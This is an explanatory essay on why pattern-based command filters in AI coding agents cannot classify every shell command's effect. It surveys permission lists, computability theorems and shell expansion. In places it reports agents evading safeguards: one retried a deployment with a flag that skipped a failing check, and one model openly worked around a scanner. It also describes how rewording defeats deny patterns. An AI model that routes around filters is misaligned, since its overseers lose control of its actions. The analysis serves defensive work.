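# Why syntactic pattern matching cannot fully classify what a shell command does

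## Shell commands, command filters and what it means to classify a command

A shell is a program that reads a line of text, called a shell command, rewrites it by fixed rules and starts the programs it names. Bash and zsh are the shells most people encounter on Linux and macOS. For example, `mkdir reports` starts the program `mkdir` and passes it the word `reports`, and `mkdir` creates a folder with that name. For most of the shell's history, people wrote the commands. Now AI agents write them too. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes.

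A shell command can do almost anything the user's account can do, so companies that build agents usually check commands before the shell runs them. A common check compares the command's text with lists of forbidden and permitted patterns. This uses few resources, happens before the command can do any damage, and relies on lists that anyone can read. Its limits are less obvious, and come partly from mathematics and partly from the way shells work.

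### From proposal to execution

The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the standard definition of the shell for Unix-like systems, describes how a shell processes a command in seven steps. Roughly, the shell splits the line into words and operators, groups them into commands, expands abbreviations such as variables and filename wildcards, connects input and output to files, and runs the resulting program. The program's name and arguments are final only after expansion, so a filter that checks the line beforehand is checking text that may still change.

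A language model cannot start a program by itself. It writes a structured request to use a tool offered by the software around it, often called a harness. Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, a manual page for Google's terminal agent, lists the fields of such a request: the exact command, an optional description to show the user, the directory to run it in, and a switch for running it in the background. The harness passes the command to a shell, and the model reads the output and writes its next request.

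An action monitor is any component that checks what an agent is doing or about to do and can stop it. A command filter is an action monitor that sits between the request and the shell and decides from a command's text, before the command runs, whether to stop it. The filter is part of the harness. Anthropic explains in the manual for its agent Claude Code that instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but do not change what the harness permits. Some products add a sandbox after the filter, which uses the operating system to limit the files, network and processes a program can reach. Without a sandbox, nothing examines the command again after the filter.

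### The three lists

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as three lists. The denylist is checked first and blocks any command that matches its patterns. Other commands are then checked against the allowlist, and those that match run without review. The remaining commands form the ask-list, which nobody has to write down. These go to an evaluator, either the user or, in newer products, an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads the proposed command and decides whether it may run.

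Products depart from this model in ways that change the outcome. Suppose a user writes one rule that requires approval for any `git` command (git tracks versions of files) and another that allows `git status`, which only lists what has changed. When the agent proposes `git status`, the result differs between Claude Code and the products covered by OpenAI's *Rules* (for its agent Codex), Docker's *Permissions*, OpenCode's *Permissions*, Zed's *Tool Permissions* and VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

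| Product | How it settles a conflict between rules | Result for `git status` |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | deny, then ask, then allow; the first match decides | asks |
| OpenAI's Codex | the most restrictive match decides | asks |
| Zed | built-in rules, then deny, confirm, allow | asks |
| Docker's agent | deny, then allow, then ask | runs |
| OpenCode | the last matching rule decides | depends on which rule comes later |
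| VS Code | a rule set to "false" beats one set to "true" | asks, unless an earlier step has already approved the command as read-only |

Deny rules are more consistent across tools. They override the other lists in Claude Code, Codex, Docker's agent and Zed. In OpenCode, however, a later allow rule can override an earlier deny rule, and in VS Code's terminal settings a "false" rule makes the editor ask for approval instead of blocking the command. The same patterns may therefore provide quite different protection in different tools.

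The ask-list is a poor safeguard when a human evaluates the prompts. Users accepted 93 percent of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 percent by August according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the proposals may simply be harmless, so Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent, while Anthropic's LLM judge blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap between them and the judge is too wide for that to explain all of it. Chen and Lin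 argue from the 93 percent figure that the denylist provides most of the protection.

### Text and effect

A syntactic property of a command is a property of its text, such as beginning with `git push`, containing the word `reports` or being longer than 10,000 characters. A semantic property is a property of what the command does when it runs, such as deleting a file or sending data to another computer. People who write denylists care about semantic properties, but the patterns they write test syntactic ones.

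The difference becomes exact when the filter and the shell appear as two functions. Write *T* for the set of all command texts and *S* for the set of all states the machine can be in, where a state takes in the files, the current directory, the variables, the installed programs and whatever other computers would send back. Then

- the filter is a function *F*: *T* → {run, ask, block};
- the effect is a function *E*: *T* × *S* → *S*, which takes a text and the state before the run and gives the state after it.

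*F* has one input and *E* has two. Chen and Lin make the same distinction in their definitions. They define a deny rule as a yes-or-no test on a command and its arguments, and an operation as a function from old states to new ones. A command performs an operation if running it produces the state that the operation yields. They note that matching is a function of "the surface form of a command invocation, not of its effect on the ...".

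Many different commands can have the same effect. For example, `mkdir reports`, `mkdir "reports"` and `mkdir ./reports` all create a folder named `reports`. Under the Open Group's rules, the shell discards a comment, which begins with `#` and runs to the end of the line, so `mkdir reports # for Monday` also has this effect. The comment could be any text, so the number of commands that create this folder is unlimited.

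Two differently written commands are semantically equivalent if they have the same effect, so equivalence depends on what counts as an effect. Chen and Lin count only the state that a command leaves behind in one aspect of the machine, such as its files, and ignore how the command reached that state. For example, if the folder `reports` already exists, `mkdir reports` fails with an error, while `mkdir -p reports` succeeds without printing a message. Neither command changes the disk, so they are equivalent by a measure that looks only at files, but not for a script that continues only if the previous step succeeded.

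The same command text can also have different effects. The file that `cat notes.txt` prints depends on the current directory. Gemini CLI carries the directory in a separate field of the request, so a rule that matches only the command string gives the same result in every folder. `npm test` runs whatever script a project's configuration file lists under "test", so editing that file can change what the command does. Even a full path may not show which file a command will reach. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the example of a symbolic link (a pointer to another location) inside a permitted folder whose target is outside that folder.

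Some designers of checks have started to supply information that the command's text doesn't contain. Uploading code with `git push` can be routine or a leak depending on who can read the destination, so Anthropic's judge now looks up whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the judge also receives the repository's current status.

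### Errors and soundness

A filter produces a false negative when it lets a forbidden command through, and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. Either error is easy to avoid on its own, because a filter that blocks everything has no false negatives and one that blocks nothing has no false positives.

Between those extremes, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic measured this on an early version of its LLM judge. A fast first stage blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary tool calls by the company's staff and missed 6.6 percent of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a slower second stage to review what the first had flagged cut the false positives to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. There were only 52 overstepping cases, so the miss rates are rough. The judge also reads the conversation, which a pattern list does not, but widening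 a deny pattern similarly tends to reduce misses and add false positives.

A sound filter never lets a forbidden effect through, though it may block harmless commands. Soundness must hold for every command, so a low error rate on a sample does not establish it. A filter gets closer to soundness by failing closed, which means blocking or asking whenever its check cannot reach an answer. Claude Code asks when it cannot fully parse a command, and always asks above 10,000 characters. OpenAI's Codex splits a chain of plain commands and tests each part, but it treats a script with variables, wildcards or redirection as one unit, so permission for a harmless part does not extend to the whole. Docker offers a mode for unattended runs in which the harness allows commands labeled safe and refuses the rest, unless the user's own rules override this. Asking counts as failing closed only to the extent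 that the evaluator answers correctly, and the 13.6 percent figure above is a reason not to assume correct answers.

### Accidents, planted commands and the search for another route

How good a filter has to be depends on where the dangerous command comes from. Anthropic lists four sources: an overeager agent that goes beyond what the user would approve, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, instructions planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. For a text filter, the relevant difference between these sources is whether the filter influenced how the command was worded.

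A filter that covers the common forms of a command can catch accidents even if it has gaps, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to evade the filter. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. An agent in that position writes the command in the ordinary way, so a pattern for the ordinary form will catch it. This is also the use that makers of filters vouch for. Anthropic describes a deny rule as covering the form of a command that Claude usually produces, and UT Austin's slides call such patterns "guardrails against accidents".

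A planted command is different because an adversary chose its words. Chen and Lin assume that this adversary knows the whole policy, which is fair because teams often keep their lists in the same repository as their code. The adversary needs only one gap, so the average miss rate matters little. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison made the same distinction between accidental damage and prompt injection, and said that injection worried him more. Docker warns against relying on permissions as a security boundary for untrusted agents, and VS Code calls its automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

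When a filter refuses an agent's command, the agent may try another, and it can do this repeatedly without malice. Anthropic's log includes an agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check and which tried again with an option to skip the check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a stronger case, in which a model built for long tasks took steps during internal use that it openly described as a way around a scanner. OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system, and paused access to the model.

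A command filter is more likely to fail when an agent can keep trying. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of the ways of writing a forbidden command, and an agent tries different ways at random. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is about 14 percent for three attempts and about 64 percent for twenty. An agent that learns from each refusal would succeed more often than one that guesses at random. Anthropic's auto mode limits *k* by stopping the model and turning to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

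### The claim under test

The claim is that no text pattern classifies every command correctly. More precisely, for a semantic property someone might want to forbid, no function *F* of the text alone blocks exactly those commands that would have the forbidden effect when run.

Part of this can be shown without a theorem. Suppose the policy forbids printing anything from a folder called `private`, and both that folder and a public one contain a file named `notes.txt`. The command `cat notes.txt` then breaks the policy only when it runs in the private folder. *F* gives the same verdict in both folders because the text is the same, so it is wrong in one of them. A sound filter has to block the command in both, even though the policy allows it in the public folder.

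Giving the filter the state as well as the text resolves the `notes.txt` example, and Anthropic's lookup of repositories suggests that it helps in practice. The filter still cannot classify every command, because a command can contain a whole program, and Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general method for deciding what programs do.

Filters can still be useful, because the claim concerns every possible command, and a team may need correct answers only for the few hundred it uses in a month. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own rules this way. They let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and they block specific dangerous ones or require review. The claim also doesn't rule out a sound filter if its users can tolerate false positives. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 denylists to study the separate, empirical question of how far ordinary ones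 fall short.

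## What computability theory proves about classifying programs

Even a filter that has the command's full text, the complete state of the machine and unlimited computing time will misjudge some commands or never finish analyzing them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, calls this obstacle "computational, not informational". The obstacle derives from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

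### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Running the program settles this only if it stops, because a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next step or never.

Turing proved that no program answers the question correctly in every case. Suppose one did, and call it HALTS. A programmer could then write a second program, CONTRARY, that runs HALTS on CONTRARY's own text and does the opposite of the answer. It loops forever if HALTS answers "stops", and it stops if HALTS answers "never stops". Either answer is wrong, so HALTS cannot exist. (A program can always obtain its own text, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene.)

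*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended the undecidability of halting to almost any question about a program's results. In modern terms, Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial extensional property for all programs. A property is *extensional* if it depends only on the function a program computes, so two programs with the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it returns the square of its input. A simple text search can decide whether a program contains the word `while`, but that property isn't extensional, because two programs can compute the same function with and without the word.

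The proof turns any decider for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Let *Q* be the property, and take a program that never stops on any input. Assume that this endless program lacks *Q* (if it has *Q*, run the argument with "not *Q*" instead). Since *Q* is non-trivial, some program *b* has it. To find out whether a program *a* halts on an input *i*:

1. Write a new program *t* that, on any input *j*, first runs *a* on *i*, throws the result away, and then runs *b* on *j*.
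2. Give the text of *t* to the decider for *Q*. Nobody has to run *t*.
3. If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* gets past its first step and computes the same function as *b*, so it has *Q*. If *a* never halts, *t* never outputs anything, like the endless program, so it lacks *Q*.

The decider's answer about *t* therefore also answers whether *a* halts on *i*. No program can answer that in every case, so the decider doesn't exist. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

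Rice worked with the sets of numbers that programs can list, and he found that his theorem still holds when every program under consideration halts on every input. If a program is guaranteed to finish, a filter can check a single run by running a copy. That guarantee is not enough to answer questions about all possible inputs, such as whether a script leaves a folder alone whatever file it receives. Rice also noted the limit of his result: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

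### From functions to actions

The author of a denylist cares about what a command does while it runs, not just what it outputs. On a machine with no folder called `reports`, the scripts `echo done` and `mkdir reports; echo done` both print `done`, but only the second creates a folder. "Creates a folder" is therefore not extensional in Rice's sense, so his theorem does not directly cover it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) and *The Two Boundaries* (2026) both apply the theorem directly to the behavior of AI agents, for example to the property "This agent only accesses approved APIs". Their conclusion is correct, but proving it takes one more step.

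The proof uses a script that runs an arbitrary program *a* on input *i* and then performs a forbidden act, represented here by `mkdir reports`. The script creates the folder if *a* halts and never reaches that command otherwise, so a filter that classified every such script correctly would solve the halting problem. The argument applies to shell scripts because the shell's variables, conditions and loops can express any computation, given unlimited memory. Pérez-Acle uses this construction for a general "forbidden operation" and credits it to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

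The argument as it stands fails if program *a* itself creates the folder and then runs forever, because the script then breaks the rule even though *a* never halts. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, deals with the same problem for viruses by redirecting everything *a* writes to a shadow copy of the file system, which the script later discards. Only the script's last line can then have the forbidden effect.

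The difficulty does not require an obscure program. Consider this script, in which `sum_of_two_primes` stands for a short function that tries every pair of primes:

```
n=4
while sum_of_two_primes "$n"; do n=$((n+2)); done
mkdir reports
```

If the shell's numbers could grow without limit, the script would create the folder exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. The conjecture remains unproven, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle ran a program of this kind for up to a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and found no violation. A control program testing a false claim, that every square is below one million, found a violation at step 1,001. The test could therefore detect violations, but only those that occurred within its step limit.

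It is easier to confirm that a script is unsafe than that it is safe. If a script performs the forbidden act, running a copy will eventually reveal it, and the number of steps it took is evidence that anyone can check. No amount of running shows that a script will never perform the act, and Pérez-Acle proves that no other kind of machine-checkable evidence can show this for every safe script. A command filter must confirm safety before execution, and for some harmless commands it would have to wait forever to do so.

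Rules about secrecy are even harder to check. Suppose a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it has read. Two outputs that match so far may differ later, so no finite observation can prove compliance. A program may also leak by ending its output for one secret and continuing it for the other, but an observer cannot tell whether an output has ended or is just slow. Pérez-Acle shows that, in this model, neither leaks nor their absence can always be confirmed.

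The construction also gives a general result about actions, analogous to Rice's theorem. Suppose a rule permits some programs and forbids others based only on their visible actions. It must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. Choose a program *q* that the rule treats the opposite way, and write a script that silently runs *a* on *i* and then behaves like *q*. The script's visible actions match those of *q* if *a* halts on *i*, and those of the silent program if it doesn't. An algorithm that applied the rule correctly to every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

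In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) define dangerous programs by equivalence instead of by actions. A program is dangerous if it computes the same function as some known dangerous program. They show that no guardrail between a model and its computer can block every such program and nothing else. They also conclude that no finite blacklist can block them all, because each program has infinitely many equivalents. This is true of a list of individual programs, but a single pattern can match infinitely many texts, and a pattern that matches everything blocks every dangerous program. The blacklist result therefore does not apply to the pattern lists in coding agents, though the guardrail result does.

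### Programs that contradict their detectors

Fred Cohen found a similar limit while studying computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves, possibly in altered form, into other programs. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) supposes that a procedure *D* can tell viruses from all other programs by examining their text. It then describes a program that applies *D* to itself and infects another program only if *D* answers "not a virus". If *D* answers "virus", the program infects nothing and so is not a virus. *D* is therefore wrong about this program whatever it answers. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), presents the result alongside experiments and concludes that defense against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

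Cohen's argument produces a specific counterexample for each detector, but that program has to contain a copy of the detector it contradicts. The halting construction works against all filters without referring to any of them. Pérez-Acle uses the same kind of self-reference as Cohen to measure how long such a counterexample must be. For a checker that never certifies an unsafe program, he builds a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. The checker can never issue that certificate, so the search never ends and the program is harmless. The checker therefore fails to clear a safe program only slightly longer than itself. In a demonstration with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the program was about 940 characters longer than the checker.

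Cohen also showed that no procedure can decide whether two versions of a program are equivalent. Suppose one could, and two programs, identical except for what they may print, each ran it on the pair. If it reported that they were equivalent, one would print 1 and the other 0, so they would differ. If it reported a difference, neither would print anything, so they would be equivalent. A command filter therefore cannot always determine whether a proposed command has the same effect as a forbidden one.

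Cohen proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, but he wrote that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. Chess and White (2000) proved in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that this second claim is false if detection must be free of errors, because there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong, even when analysts have a sample of the virus and understand it completely.

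Their virus changes as it spreads. Each copy contains a subroutine that determines whether the copy spreads or exits, and the virus replaces that subroutine with a randomly chosen program in the next copy. Any detector is itself a program, so it is one of the possible choices. A copy that contains the detector runs it on itself, exits if the detector returns "infected", and spreads otherwise, so the detector is wrong about that copy. The result also holds under a looser standard that allows a detector for this virus to flag any other virus too.

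Chess and White drew modest practical conclusions. A scanner that flagged the copy that merely exits would be formally wrong, but no user would complain, because the copy differs from a working virus by only one subroutine. They called their title "deliberately somewhat provocative" and saw no reason why a program could not detect such viruses well enough in practice. They wrote that the theorems do allow people to dismiss, without detailed study, any claim to detect all viruses, known and unknown.

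### What a check can give up

These results concern a check that always finishes, always answers yes or no, and is right about every program in a language that can express any computation. Dropping one of those requirements can make a check possible.

The most useful concession is to accept errors on one side. A static analysis, which works out what a program may do without running it, can compute a set of possible actions that is certain to include all the real ones. This is an over-approximation. If the forbidden act lies outside the set, the program is safe. If it lies inside, the program may still be harmless, but a sound filter has to block it. Abstract interpretation is a systematic way to compute such sets. It follows a program step by step using descriptions of values, such as "between 0 and 10", in place of the values themselves. Take a policy that forbids creating a folder called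 `archive`, and this script:

```
n=0
while [ "$n" -lt 10 ]; do n=$((n+2)); done
if [ "$n" -eq 11 ]; then mkdir archive; fi
```

The script adds 2 to `n` until `n` is at least 10, then creates the folder if `n` is 11. It never creates the folder, because `n` stops at 10.

An analysis that tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of `n` cannot show that `mkdir archive` never runs. It starts with the range 0 to 0 and repeats the loop, widening the range until it stops changing. The loop body runs only when `n` is at most 9, and adding 2 to 9 gives 11, so the range settles at 0 to 11. After the loop `n` must be at least 10, which leaves 10 and 11. Since 11 is still possible, `mkdir archive` might run, and the filter blocks a harmless script. An analysis that tracks only whether `n` is odd or even can rule out 11, because `n` starts even and stays even when the script adds 2. With that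 analysis, the filter lets the script run.

Both analyses are sound because their descriptions always include the true value, and they differ only in which harmless scripts they block. When a range keeps growing, an analysis of this kind can jump to "no upper limit", so it finishes even when the loop it is analyzing doesn't. It would do this on the Goldbach script, conclude that `mkdir reports` might run, and block the script. A designer can keep adding better descriptions, but by the halting argument, the analysis will always block some harmless scripts.

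A check can also answer "unknown". The analysis may be the same, but a result of "might run" now leads to a question for the user or an LLM judge instead of a refusal. According to Pérez-Acle, a filter can succeed exactly when there is a checkable set that contains every program it must allow and none that it must stop. Any other program can be in the set or not, so the filter need not classify every program. A list of the harmless commands that a team uses is such a set.

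A sound rule rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on complete collections of tiny abstract machines, using the crudest sound rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. That rule admitted 71.9 percent of the harmless machines with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. The rule resembles a denylist that searches for a forbidden word, except that in these machines the operation has only one name.

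Bounding the running time also makes the question answerable. Running a copy of a script for *T* steps shows whether it performs the forbidden act within *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proves, again using self-reference, that no always-correct method can be much faster in the worst case. A script can run the check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicts, and it has time to do so if the check finishes well before the deadline. He tested eight checkers on such scripts, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the script for the whole period was right. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the period and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation's name, were each wrong at every deadline about the script built to contradict them. An always-correct check before execution therefore takes about as long, in the worst case, as running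 the script in a sandbox. The result covers only the first *T* steps, so the system must stop the script at that point.

The remaining option is to restrict the language so that every program stops within a predictable number of steps. The halting argument then no longer applies. Cohen listed systems "without general interpretation of information" among the few that could be protected from viruses, but thought them of little practical interest. Restricted command languages for agents, discussed later, take this approach.

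Monitoring a program as it runs also avoids the problem, because the monitor only has to detect the forbidden act when the program attempts it. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a monitor could not be perfect, provided someone can define the forbidden behavior precisely. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) characterizes the policies that a gate in front of an agent's tool calls can enforce.

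### Finite machines and short commands

Halting is undecidable for machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory, which makes it decidable for them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states. A program that runs for more steps than that must have repeated a state, and because the machine is deterministic, it will repeat forever. A checker can therefore determine whether the program halts by running it for 2^*m* steps.

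This takes too many steps to be useful. Evans gives the example of a very small computer with 16 kilobytes of memory. It has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits (the essay mistakenly prints 81 digits). Pérez-Acle shows that, for programs using *m* bits, any always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^*m* steps on some program whose length is only proportional to *m*. The checker also needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

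Franco and Gershenson obtain a related result for agents. They limit the length of the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of its tools, and they assume that dangerous requests can be recognized efficiently. Whether the agent will ever make such a request is then decidable, but the problem can be PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for such problems. Removing any of the three limits makes the question undecidable again.

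Even short commands can be hard to judge. There are finitely many texts below any length limit, so a complete and correct table of verdicts exists for a given machine state. But the table would be too large to be practical, since there are about 10^39 strings of just 20 printable characters. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can list, for every length limit, all the programs within that limit that are equivalent to a dangerous program, even though each list is finite.

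Short texts can also start long computations. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) applies this to viruses of limited length. The paper uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. This is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly.

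His virus carries a formula with *N* variables, a counter that starts at 0, and a flag that starts at "false". Each new generation reads the binary digits of the counter as true and false values, tries them in the formula, sets the flag to "true" if the formula comes out true, and adds 1 to the counter. After 2^*N* generations, the virus has tried every combination. The formula "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀" has four combinations, and the flag changes when the virus tries *x*₀ false and *x*₁ true. A program with the counter at 2^*N* and the flag at "true" is a descendant of the original virus exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A detector that always identified descendants quickly and correctly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

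The argument shows that reliable identification is at least as hard as satisfiability. The completeness claimed in the title would also require a proof that a positive answer is always easy to check, but hardness alone answers the objection about length. Spinellis also makes clear that this difficulty is easy to avoid. A detector that flags every program containing the virus's copying rule, whatever the flag and counter say, runs in time proportional to the program's length and misses nothing. Its false positives are programs that hardly anyone will ever have on a computer.

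### Why patterns are weaker than other static analysis

The theorems so far limit even the best possible analysis, but many denylists use regular expressions or simple wildcards, which are much weaker. Rabin and Scott (1959) studied the model behind them in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. A finite automaton reads a text one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. It accepts or rejects the text depending on the state it ends in. Regular expressions, in the textbook sense, describe exactly the sets of texts that finite automata can accept.

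A matcher with a fixed number of states cannot handle text that nests to any depth, as shell commands can. In `echo $(basename $(pwd))`, `pwd` prints the current directory's path, `basename` keeps the last part of it, and `echo` prints that part. Finding where an inner command ends requires pairing each opening bracket with its closing one.

No automaton with a finite number of states can accept a row of opening brackets followed by a row of closing brackets exactly when the rows are equally long. If an automaton has *k* states, there are *k* + 1 possible numbers of opening brackets from 0 to *k*, so two different numbers, *i* and *j*, must leave it in the same state. If *i* closing brackets follow in both cases, the brackets match in the first text but not in the second. The automaton still ends in the same state on both, so it either accepts both or rejects both, and is wrong about one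 of them.

A parser, a program that recovers the grammatical structure of a text, handles nested brackets with a stack. It adds an entry for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket, so the stack grows with the depth of nesting. Regular expressions can match nesting up to a fixed depth, and some modern versions go beyond the textbook definition by adding recursion. A parser can identify `mkdir reports` as the last command in the Goldbach script, but it cannot determine whether the shell will ever reach it.

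A weak check can still be sound if it blocks more. A pattern that refuses every command containing `$(` doesn't need to pair brackets, but it also refuses the harmless `echo` above. A pattern for `mkdir archive` blocks the harmless script with the counter, just as the analysis of ranges did. The two methods give different results if the script reads the folder's name from a file. The text then doesn't contain `archive`, so the pattern doesn't match, whereas an abstract interpretation records that the name could be anything and blocks the command. Ordinary deny patterns therefore allow some harmful commands and block some harmless ones, while a sound analysis errs only by blocking too much.

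The same weakness makes pattern lists easy to audit. Algorithms can decide whether two textbook regular expressions match the same texts, or whether one covers everything that another matches, so a team can find redundant or contradictory rules automatically. These algorithms cannot determine whether the rules cover every way of deleting a file, because that depends on what commands do.

### What the theorems leave unmeasured

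An impossibility theorem guarantees that a filter will make at least one error, but it applies equally to a filter that fails once in a billion commands and to one that fails on every other command. Pérez-Acle looked for hard cases in 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent of them performed the forbidden operation, usually early in the run. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length and 30.2 percent at the longest. With 32 steps, it missed 0.2 percent at the longest length, and with 128 or more it missed none at any length.

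Hard cases were rare in that sample, although a program written to contradict a particular checker defeats it every time. Neither finding transfers directly to agents, because their commands are not random strings of instructions and most are not attacks. In a shell, unlike on the toy machine, one word can also start a large program. *The Two Boundaries* argues that checking behavior fails structurally, but grants that several imperfect layers together can be "safe enough for many deployments". Whether a given filter is good enough depends on how often it errs on the commands that agents and attackers write, which has to be measured.

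## How the shell turns text into actions

A shell rewrites its instructions in a series of steps before running them, unlike the toy machines in Pérez-Acle's tests, which run theirs as written. The Open Group sets the order of these steps for all standard shells.

### One command, step by step

Suppose a user called ana is writing a book. Her current folder contains the files `intro.txt`, `end.txt`, `ch1.txt`, `ch2.txt` and `ana notes.txt`, whose name includes a space. In her shell, the variable `n` has the value 2 and the variable `drafts` has the value `intro.txt end.txt`. She has also defined `peek` as an alias, or abbreviation, for `head -n`. The program `head` prints the first lines of files. She types:

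```
peek $((n+1)) $drafts "$(whoami) notes.txt" ch*.txt > preview.txt
```

This saves the first three lines of each of the five files to `preview.txt`. The shell does this in nine steps. The square brackets below mark where each piece begins and ends and are not part of the text.

1. The shell splits the line into tokens, which are words and operators. Spaces separate words unless they are inside quotes. The shell doesn't replace anything yet.

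   ```
   [peek] [$((n+1))] [$drafts] ["$(whoami) notes.txt"] [ch*.txt] [>] [preview.txt]
   ```

2. Since `peek` is an alias and stands where a command name belongs, the shell substitutes the alias's value and splits that into tokens as well.

   ```
   [head] [-n] [$((n+1))] [$drafts] ["$(whoami) notes.txt"] [ch*.txt] [>] [preview.txt]
   ```

3. The shell parses the tokens. It finds a single command and sets the redirection, `> preview.txt`, aside for later.

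   ```
   [head] [-n] [$((n+1))] [$drafts] ["$(whoami) notes.txt"] [ch*.txt]
   ```

4. Working from left to right, the shell expands home-directory abbreviations (`~`), variables, command substitutions and arithmetic. For the command substitution `$(whoami)`, it runs the program `whoami`, which prints the user's name, and inserts the output.

   ```
   [head] [-n] [3] [intro.txt end.txt] ["ana notes.txt"] [ch*.txt]
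   ```

5. In field splitting, the shell divides the results of unquoted expansions at spaces, tabs and line breaks. The quotes protect `ana notes.txt`.

   ```
   [head] [-n] [3] [intro.txt] [end.txt] ["ana notes.txt"] [ch*.txt]
   ```

6. The shell replaces the filename pattern `ch*.txt` with the names of the files that match it.

   ```
   [head] [-n] [3] [intro.txt] [end.txt] ["ana notes.txt"] [ch1.txt] [ch2.txt]
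   ```

7. The shell removes the quotes that were in the original text.

   ```
   [head] [-n] [3] [intro.txt] [end.txt] [ana notes.txt] [ch1.txt] [ch2.txt]
   ```

8. The shell carries out the redirection. It creates `preview.txt`, or empties it if it already exists, and connects the command's output to it. The list of words stays the same, and `head` never receives the name `preview.txt`.

9. The shell looks up the name `head`. It checks first for commands built into the shell and for functions that the user has defined, and then searches the folders listed in the variable `PATH`, in order. It finds `/usr/bin/head` and starts it with seven arguments.

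   ```
   /usr/bin/head  [-n] [3] [intro.txt] [end.txt] [ana notes.txt] [ch1.txt] [ch2.txt]
   ```

### The same text in a different state

Tokenizing, parsing and quote removal need only the text they are given, but the other steps use facts from outside that text, so changing one of those facts changes what ana's command does.

| Change on the machine | Step affected | Effect of the unchanged command |
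|---|---|---|
| The shell has no alias `peek` | alias substitution | The shell cannot find `peek`, but has already created `preview.txt` |
| `n` is 9 | arithmetic | `head` prints ten lines of each file |
| The shell splits at colons instead of spaces | field splitting | `head` looks for one file called `intro.txt end.txt` |
| The folder also contains `ch3.txt` | filename patterns | `head` reads a sixth file |
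| An option forbids overwriting, and `preview.txt` exists | redirection | The redirection fails and `head` doesn't start |
| ana has defined a function called `head` | name lookup | The function runs instead of the program |
| An earlier folder in `PATH` contains another `head` | name lookup | That program runs instead |

The language settings can affect which files match a pattern such as `[a-m]*`, because they determine the sorting order of letters. A shell may also save the location of a program it has found and skip the search next time.

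Starting a fresh shell for every command removes some of this dependence. A new shell does not inherit aliases, and it resets the characters at which it splits fields. By default, Bash ignores aliases unless it is running interactively. But a new shell still inherits environment variables, including `PATH`, and an interactive one may run a start-up file that defines aliases and functions.

In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues describe a 2015 bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a video game store. The script used a command substitution to find its own folder and stored the result in a variable. If a user started the script from inside that folder without giving a path, the substitution failed and left the variable empty. More than 300 lines later, a command meant to delete the contents of Steam's folder instead applied to the top level of the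 file system and deleted every file the user had permission to delete. The text of the command was the same on machines where it worked as intended, so its effect depended on the variable's value.

### Checking a command before expansion

Ana's command reads `end.txt`, although she didn't type that name. A filter that searches commands for `end.txt` would miss hers but match `echo "end.txt is finished"`, which only prints a sentence.

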